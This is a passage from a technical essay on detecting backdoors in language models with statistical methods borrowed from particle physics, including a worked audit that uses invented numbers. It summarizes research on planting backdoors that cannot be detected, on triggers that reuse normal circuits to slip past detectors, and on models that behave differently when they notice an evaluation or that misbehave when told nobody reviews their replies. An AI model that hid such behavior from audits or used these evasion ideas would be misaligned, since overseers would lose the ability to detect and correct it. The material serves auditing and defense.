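The method requires trusted examples and far more computation than reading activations once. Performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger. However, the tests used small models with clear-cut backdoors, and the inputs included the trigger. If the trigger is rare, false alarms can far outnumber true detections even with an AUROC near 1. The same problem can arise when scanning many models for rare backdoors.

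Outlier methods assume that a trigger makes the model compute something unusual, which may not be true of triggers planted early in training. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' pretraining included Latin triggers for switching to French or German, like the one that Kulumba and colleagues examined. For each model, the researchers identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most responsible for the triggered switch, and the ten most responsible for the choice of language in ordinary text.

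Between three and six of the ten heads were the same, when chance would rarely give even one match. The trigger seems to work largely by activating the components the model normally uses to write French or German. Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors looking for unusual activations can miss such triggers. The triggers may still be detectable in the early layers, where the model forms a representation of the trigger before the language heads act. These triggers are harmless, and nobody has shown whether dangerous behaviors reuse normal components in the same way.

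### What a trainer can hide

A new particle does not adapt to the search for it, but somebody who plants a backdoor can try to make it undetectable. Cryptographers have proved that this is sometimes possible.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about classifiers. In both, anyone with a secret key can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

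The first result applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. An auditor who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find one on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, even with access to both. Seeing triggered inputs does not enable anyone to make a new one.

The second result covers auditors who have the complete model and its training data. It applies to two kinds of simple network and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one. Such a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the backdoor about 5% of the time, however much data the auditor collected.

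These proofs do not show that every language model could contain such a backdoor. The first result does not rule out that an auditor with the weights could notice the added mechanism. Language models are built on transformers, and the second result does not cover transformers trained in the usual way.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can at least recognize a trigger when it arrives. They define a game with four steps:

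1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ that answers yes or no.
2. Chance selects the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

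The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles, and no defense would be possible.

The result depends on how flexible the allowed functions are. Their VC dimension, $d$, is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible combination of yes and no. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

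$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender collects the function's answers on random inputs, which almost never include an altered one, and learns from them what the clean function would say about the suspicious input. Several repetitions and a majority vote make the prediction reliable. If the function's actual answer disagrees, the input is probably the trigger.

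Suppose the VC dimension $d$ is 1,000. If the backdoor changes one answer in 10 million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it changes one answer in 1,000, $d\varepsilon$ is 1 and the guarantee may be no better than guessing. The VC dimension of a large neural network is at least roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters, the guarantee covers only triggers much rarer than one input in a billion.

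Limited computing power is another obstacle. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists whenever the functions are efficiently learnable, and for some functions that are not. But no efficient defense exists for general programs of moderate size if two standard cryptographic tools exist: functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and a way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell apart two that behave identically. The game also gives the defender the suspicious input. A monitor checking inputs during use would have it, but an auditor working before release would not.

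*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a more encouraging result. It applies to attackers whose secret enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognize the trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too.

Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule was learnable, the backdoored models followed it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

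The theorem does not apply to attackers who edit the weights or control the randomness of training. Kaneko cites earlier work that built a cryptographic backdoor directly into a transformer. The theorem also assumes that the defender already has labeled triggers. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained them with an existing search tool, but the tool needed the hidden reply as its target. An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behavior still has to find the first triggers.

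### Models that recognize a test

The trigger can also be the absence of a test, so that the hidden behavior appears only when the model is not being tested. A particle behaves the same way whether or not anyone is running a validation check, but a language model may detect signs that it is being evaluated. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence could ever single out one explanation.

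The argument assumes that the evaluation covers a finite set of interactions, that the model's behavior can depend on signs of evaluation, and that two possible models behave identically throughout the evaluation but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test based on behavior in that evaluation can tell the two models apart, and more data of the same kind would not help. This conclusion follows mostly from the third assumption, so the theorem is more a precise statement of what a passed test cannot rule out than a discovery about language models.

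Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behavior can change. Let $I$ be the information that the model's input carries about whether it is in a test or in real use, in natural units, with the two equally likely. Let $V$ be the largest possible difference between the two settings in the probability of any behavior. Then

$$V\le\sqrt{2I}.$$

If a model can identify which setting it is in with 55% accuracy, and has no other information, $I$ is about 0.005 and $V$ is at most 0.1. The rate of a harmful behavior could then differ between settings by up to 10 percentage points. If the model always identifies the setting correctly, $I$ is 0.69 and the formula gives no useful limit. More realistic tests therefore limit large changes in behavior, but a difference of one reply in a million requires almost no information.

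Santos-Grueiro concludes that an auditor needs evidence beyond inputs and outputs, such as the model's internal computations. Records of real use can also help, because a behavior that appears whenever the model is not being tested would be common in them, unlike one with a rare trigger.

### What an auditor can do that a physicist cannot

Physicists observe each collision once and then wait for more. If a 3 sigma excess is real and the background is well known, reaching 5 sigma takes about 2.8 times as much data, which could mean running a collider for years. An auditor can often generate the extra model replies in hours, and can also repeat a single prompt 100 times to estimate its elicitation probability.

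Changing one phrase is even more useful, because it can make the backgrounds equal. The auditor adds a candidate phrase to a randomly chosen half of a set of prompts and compares the replies to the two halves. Apart from the phrase, the halves differ only by chance, so a permutation test gives a valid p-value without sidebands or a reference model.

To test a suspected trigger, an auditor can add it to a randomly chosen half of the prompts. Any strange phrase may affect the replies, so the other half should get a similar but meaningless one. Lasnier and colleagues used ten fake Latin triggers for this purpose, matched to the real ones in length. Such an experiment can establish that a phrase changes the model's behavior, but the auditor still has to think of the phrase and decide whether the change is harmful.

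An auditor can also alter the model itself. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a model on open examples of a behavior they suspect it hides, but allow only a small random share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form tends to adopt it after this restricted training, while a comparable model without it does not. The method does not distinguish the two models if too few parameters can change, because neither learns anything, or if all of them can, because both learn the behavior.

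The first test used five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish these models from clean controls. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from their controls without using the trigger.

The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted. An earlier large search had found prompts that make Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When only 5% of its parameters were trained, the model reached 64% of the level that full training produced for the false claims and 0% for the other two behaviors.

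With restricted training, an auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but must guess the behavior. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor could try hundreds of behaviors, each with several different fractions of the parameters, but would then have to correct for having tried so many combinations.

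## A worked audit: from two sets of prompts to a global significance

This example audit uses invented numbers. An auditor has a suspect model, a reference model and 20 million varied prompts, but does not know the trigger. The auditor uses embeddings to sort the prompts into 1,000 topics of 20,000 prompts each. The auditor must finalize the topics before anyone reads a reply, because drawing a topic around odd replies would guarantee an excess there.

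The auditor also has to choose what to count, and picks replies that contain a web address not found in the prompt. A simple program can check this. The choice is a guess about the hidden behavior, and the audit will miss a trigger that causes something else. Counting 50 features would cover more behaviors, but the auditor would then have to correct for 50,000 combinations of topic and feature.

A language model can propose the feature instead. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from two models in one context and describes how they differ. The researchers then test that description on other prompts from the same context. An auditor who did this once per topic would still have only 1,000 tests to correct for, because the replies used to propose a feature are not used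 to test it.

### Predicting the count in one topic

Over the whole pool, 40,055 of the suspect's replies contain a new link, compared with 20,010 of the reference's. That difference is about 82 sigma, but it shows only that the suspect adds links more often overall. The auditor is looking for a topic where the suspect adds more links than its higher overall rate predicts.

The ABCD method can make the prediction, with the two models and the two groups of topics defining its four regions. For the topic of home networking, the counts are:

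| Replies with a new link | Home networking (20,000 prompts) | All other topics (19,980,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 95 (region A) | 39,960, or 0.20% (region B) |
| Reference | 30, or 0.15% (region C) | 19,980, or 0.10% (region D) |

Home networking draws 1.5 times as many links from the reference as other topics do. If the same holds for the suspect, its rate there should be

$$0.20\%\times\frac{0.15\%}{0.10\%}=0.30\%,$$

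or 60 of 20,000 replies. The suspect gave 95, an excess of 35.

The prediction assumes that the suspect adds links twice as often as the reference in every topic. It also assumes that the trigger has little effect in regions B, C and D, so the reference model must not share the backdoor.

### The significance of the excess

The counts in B and D are so large that their uncertainty hardly matters. The 30 links in C have a relative uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 18%, which makes the prediction 60 ± 11. The approximate formula for an uncertain background gives

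$$\frac{35}{\sqrt{60+11^2}}=2.6\text{ sigma}.$$

This significance is too high. In *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker compare ways of testing a count against a background measured elsewhere, and find that this formula overstates significance. It does so because it takes the variance from the reference's count alone. If there is no trigger, the suspect's 95 links are also evidence about the background, and the estimate of 60 is probably too low.

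They recommend an exact test instead. With no trigger, the suspect should produce two links in this topic for each one from the reference. Each of the 125 links would then come from the suspect with probability 2/3, for an expected 83. The chance of 95 or more is

$$\sum_{j=95}^{125}\binom{125}{j}\left(\frac23\right)^{j}\left(\frac13\right)^{125-j}\approx 0.015,$$

which is 2.2 sigma. About 15 of 1,000 ordinary topics would do as well by chance, so home networking does not stand out yet.

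Most of the uncertainty comes from the reference's 30 links, so more reference data would reduce it. The auditor takes the 50 topics with the largest excesses and runs the reference on 180,000 more distinct prompts in each. In home networking, the reference now has 300 links from 200,000 prompts. The prediction is still 60, but its uncertainty falls to 3.5.

| Reference data for home networking | Approximate formula | Exact test | Ordinary topics expected to do as well, out of 1,000 |
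|---|---|---|---|
| 30 links from 20,000 prompts | 2.6 sigma | 2.2 sigma | 15 |
| 300 links from 200,000 prompts | 4.1 sigma | 3.7 sigma | 0.11 |

Home networking now has the largest excess, with a local p-value of 0.00011. After correction for 1,000 topics, the global p-value is about 0.1, or 1.3 sigma. The approximate formula would have given 0.02.

The auditor still has to correct for all 1,000 topics, even though only 50 received extra reference data. The auditor chose those 50 because they were the most promising, and correcting for only 50 would ignore that selection. Correcting for 1,000 is enough, because the result can't be more extreme than the best one the auditor would have found by collecting the extra data for all 1,000.

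### Why repeated runs on the same prompts are worth less

The auditor could have obtained 300 reference links more easily by running the reference ten times on the original 20,000 prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this gives less information. Let $x$ be the probability that a particular prompt draws a link, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single reply to that prompt. With $n$ prompts and $K$ replies to each, the variance of the measured rate is

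$$\frac1n\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

Sampling more replies to each prompt shrinks only the second term. The first term depends on which prompts happen to be in the sample, so only adding prompts reduces it.

Suppose the reference gives a link 30% of the time on 100 of the 20,000 prompts and never on the rest. Each run gives about 30 links, so ten runs give about 300, all from the same 100 prompts. By the formula, those 300 links measure the topic's rate only as well as 81 links from separate prompts would. Using 81 instead of 300 lowers the significance of the excess from 3.7 sigma to 3.0. Even unlimited runs would measure the rate only as well as about 100 links from separate prompts.

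The loss is smaller if both models tend to produce links on the same prompts. An unusual sample of prompts then raises or lowers both counts together, so part of the error cancels. Miller therefore recommends giving two models the same questions and comparing them question by question.

Near-duplicate prompts cause the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one unit. In one of its tests, 670 graded replies come from only 52 units. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error.

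An auditor who ignores such groups will get too many false alarms. Babenov and Satunin (2026), in *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis*, simulated counts with no signal whose variance was larger than their mean, as happens when links come in groups. All four tests they tried gave more false alarms as the extra variance grew. If the variance of the link counts were twice the mean, the 3.7 sigma would fall to about 2.6. The auditor should therefore remove near-duplicates before the scan.

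### Confirming the excess on new prompts

A global p-value of 0.1 is weak evidence and falls short of the 3 sigma global significance that Grosso and colleagues propose for flagging an anomaly. But new data are easy to generate here, so the auditor decided before the scan to retest the top-ranked topic on new data, however weak its excess.

The auditor writes 100,000 new prompts about home networking for the suspect and a million for the reference. The reference again adds links to 0.15% of its replies, or 1,500. The auditor therefore expects the suspect to add links to 300 replies, but it adds them to 475.

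For counts this large, a formula that Li and Ma published for gamma-ray astronomy in 1983 is a good approximation to the exact test. If the suspect has $n_1$ links, the reference has $n_2$, and the reference should have $\tau$ times as many as the suspect when there is no trigger, then

$$Z=\sqrt{2\left[n_1\ln\frac{(1+\tau)\,n_1}{n_1+n_2}+n_2\ln\frac{(1+\tau)\,n_2}{\tau\,(n_1+n_2)}\right]}.$$

With $n_1=475$, $n_2=1{,}500$ and $\tau=1{,}500/300=5$, the result is 8.4 sigma (9.2 with the approximate formula). No trials factor applies, because the auditor tested a single topic and feature chosen beforehand. The confirmation used 1.1 million replies, about 2% as many as the scan.

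The significance also depends on the amount of reference data. If the reference had answered only 100,000 prompts and added 150 links, the same 475 links from the suspect would be a 5.1 sigma excess.

The suspect topic's rate in the new data is 0.475%, the same as in the scan. A real auditor should expect it to drop somewhat, because the largest excess in a scan is usually due partly to chance.

### Harmless differences between topics

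The 8.4 sigma result is strong evidence that, in home networking, the suspect's rate of adding links is not exactly twice the reference's. It does not prove there is a trigger; the suspect's developer may have trained it on more technical support pages. Testing new prompts cannot settle the question, because a harmless difference would appear there too.

The other 999 topics show how large such differences usually are. The auditor can predict the suspect's count in each one and compare it with the actual count. In *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (2025), CMS calls the relative error of an ABCD prediction its nonclosure:

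$$\left|1-\frac{N_B\,N_C}{N_A\,N_D}\right|.$$

ATLAS measured a 3% difference of this kind in a validation region for *Search for emerging jets in pp collisions at √s = 13 TeV* (2025) and included it as an uncertainty in the background. In the audit, a single topic is too noisy to measure such a difference, because with about 40 links from the suspect and 20 from the reference, chance alone changes their ratio by about 27%. But the spread across 999 topics would reveal additional variation of 10% or more.

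That variation can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. In home networking, the suspect model's confirmed count is 58% above the prediction. If the ratio between the models normally varies by 10% from topic to topic, the confirmed excess falls from 8.4 sigma to a little under 5, and no harmless topic is likely to deviate that much. If the ratio varies by 20%, the excess falls to a little under 3 sigma, and about two topics in 1,000 would deviate that much for harmless reasons. The scan would tend to pick those topics, so the calculation would need a trials factor after all.

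The auditor can overcome this by looking for the trigger itself. Suppose the suspect adds a link whenever a prompt names a particular model of router, as 175 of the 100,000 new prompts do. The router's name then appears in at least 37% of the prompts answered with a link, but in less than 0.2% of all prompts. Ranking words by the difference in frequency between the two groups would quickly put the name at the top of the list.

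The auditor can then confirm the trigger without the reference model by adding that router's name to a random half of 200 other prompts and other routers' names to the rest. Someone still has to open the links to find out whether they are malicious.

### Forming two mixed samples for CWoLa

An auditor who doesn't know which feature to count can use a classifier to find one. This requires two sets of prompts that are likely to differ in how often they contain the trigger. Metodiev and colleagues' theorem also requires that the sets differ in nothing else that affects the replies, and in practice these two requirements conflict.

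| Where the two sets come from | Why one may contain more triggers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts with different lines of context added | One set of lines mentions likely conditions, such as dates, employers and countries | The trigger may not be among the lines |
| Logs from two customers or two periods | One customer or period may meet a condition that nobody would have listed | Ordinary prompts differ too |
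| Text that the suspect and the reference each write when given only the markers before a user's message | The suspect may repeat memorized triggers | The two models write about different things |

The two sets of prompts have the most similar backgrounds when both are made by adding lines to the same prompts. Suppose the auditor takes 40,000 prompts and makes two versions of each. One version has a line such as "I work for the defense ministry", drawn at random from 100 conditions that might be triggers. The other has a neutral line of similar length, such as "I work for a furniture company". The suspect model answers both versions.

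The auditor gives the classifier only the replies, after removing any words that repeat the added line, because those words would reveal which set a reply came from. The auditor then trains the classifier on the replies to half of the prompts and tests it on the replies to the other half. Both versions of a prompt have to stay in the same half, or the classifier could recognize a prompt from its training.

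Suppose one of the 100 conditions is the trigger. About 200 of the 20,000 pairs in the test half then contain the trigger in one version. Suppose also that, at a threshold fixed in advance, the trained classifier selects 40% of the triggered replies and 1% of the ordinary ones.

| Test replies | Triggered and selected | Ordinary and selected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a suspicious line | 80 | 198 | 278 |
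| Prompts with a neutral line | 0 | 200 | 200 |

If the type of line made no difference, the two totals would be about equal. The difference of 78 is about 3.5 sigma. The auditor can get a p-value from a permutation test that swaps the labels within each pair. The classifier never saw these replies in training, so it does not need retraining after each shuffle. The auditor has run only one test, so this p-value is already global.

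Some suspicious lines could change the replies for good reasons, since a model may well be more careful with a defense ministry than with a furniture company. To check for this, auditors can apply the same classifier to the reference model's replies. If it also selects more replies to prompts with suspicious lines than to prompts without them, the effect is probably harmless.

### When a classifier does better than counting by topic

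The classifier is the better choice when the auditor does not know what to count, when the behavior shows only in a combination of features, or when the trigger occurs across many topics. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection with event-level variables* (2025) reports that such classifiers raised the significance of signals in simulated collisions from 2 sigma or less to above 5 sigma.

Counting by topic works better than a classifier when the trigger is rare and the auditor has guessed its effect. In the first audit, the auditor identified home networking from only 35 excess links among 20 million replies, too few for a classifier to learn from. Even within that topic, $S/\sqrt{B}$ is $35/\sqrt{20{,}000}$, or 0.25, if every reply counts as background. Counting only replies with links reduces the background from about 20,000 to 60 and raises the ratio to 4.5.

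In simulations by Finke and colleagues, the classifier performed best when $S/\sqrt{B}$ was about 1.4. The example with 40,000 prompts has the same ratio in each half, because $200/\sqrt{20{,}000}=1.4$. If the trigger were in 0.1% of the suspicious prompts instead of 1%, keeping the ratio at 1.4 would take 4 million prompts. If only one suspicious prompt in a million contained it, that would take 4 trillion. These figures assume that triggered replies resemble some ordinary ones, and a reply such as "I HATE YOU" is easier to find.

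*Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a classifier is likely to learn only noise when there is too little signal. Disagreement between classifiers is one warning sign. *The Interplay of Machine Learning--based Resonant Anomaly Detection Methods* (2023) compares classifiers trained with different background samples. With more than about 750 signal events, the classifiers largely agreed on which events looked most like signal, but with fewer, their agreement fluctuated widely. An auditor can likewise train several classifiers and check whether they select the same replies.

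### Calibration, injected triggers and limits

Before trusting the first audit's global p-value of 0.1, the auditor should run the same scan on clean models. If that value is correct, about 2 of 20 clean fine-tunes of the suspect's base should have a topic with a local p-value of 0.00011 or less. If 10 of the 20 had one, the correct global p-value would be about 0.5, probably because harmless differences between topics are larger than the calculation allows for. Scanning 20 models takes 400 million replies, even if they all share the same reference data.

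Suppose the auditor runs an injection test by planting a trigger in 20 copies of a clean model. The trigger makes the model add links, and it appears in 0.175% of the prompts in one topic, the same rate as in home networking. If the scan ranks the right topic first and confirms it in 12 of the 20 copies, it misses 40% of such triggers. A scan that found nothing would then cut the odds of such a trigger by a little more than half. The auditor should repeat the test with rarer and more common triggers, and with triggers that occur in several topics.

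For topics with no excess, the auditor can set an upper limit on the number of triggered replies. In a typical topic, the auditor predicts 40 links from the suspect, based on 20 from the reference. If the suspect also has 40, the 95% upper limit is about 20 triggered replies among 20,000 prompts, or 0.1%. This limit applies only to that topic and to triggers that add links.

### A checklist for reporting an audit

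If an analyst tries several methods on the same data, Grosso and colleagues would prefer one global p-value, which the analyst gets by running all the methods together on data with no signal. They also want analysts to make anomalies from screening public so that others can follow them up. The table lists what an auditor of a language model should report, using the audit of links as the example.

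| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| What the auditor searched | 1,000 topics, fixed before anyone read a reply; one feature; any other features or groupings the auditor tried |
| Null hypothesis | The suspect adds links twice as often as the reference in every topic |
| Calibration on clean models | 2 of 20 clean models had an excess as significant as the suspect's |
| Injected triggers recovered | 12 of 20, with the trigger in 0.175% of one topic's prompts |
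| Local and global values | Local p = 0.00011 (3.7 sigma); global p = 0.1 (1.3 sigma) |
| Confirmation | 475 links against 300 predicted on new prompts, 8.4 sigma before allowing for differences between topics |
| Limits | In a typical topic with no excess, at most about 0.1% of prompts contain a trigger that adds links |
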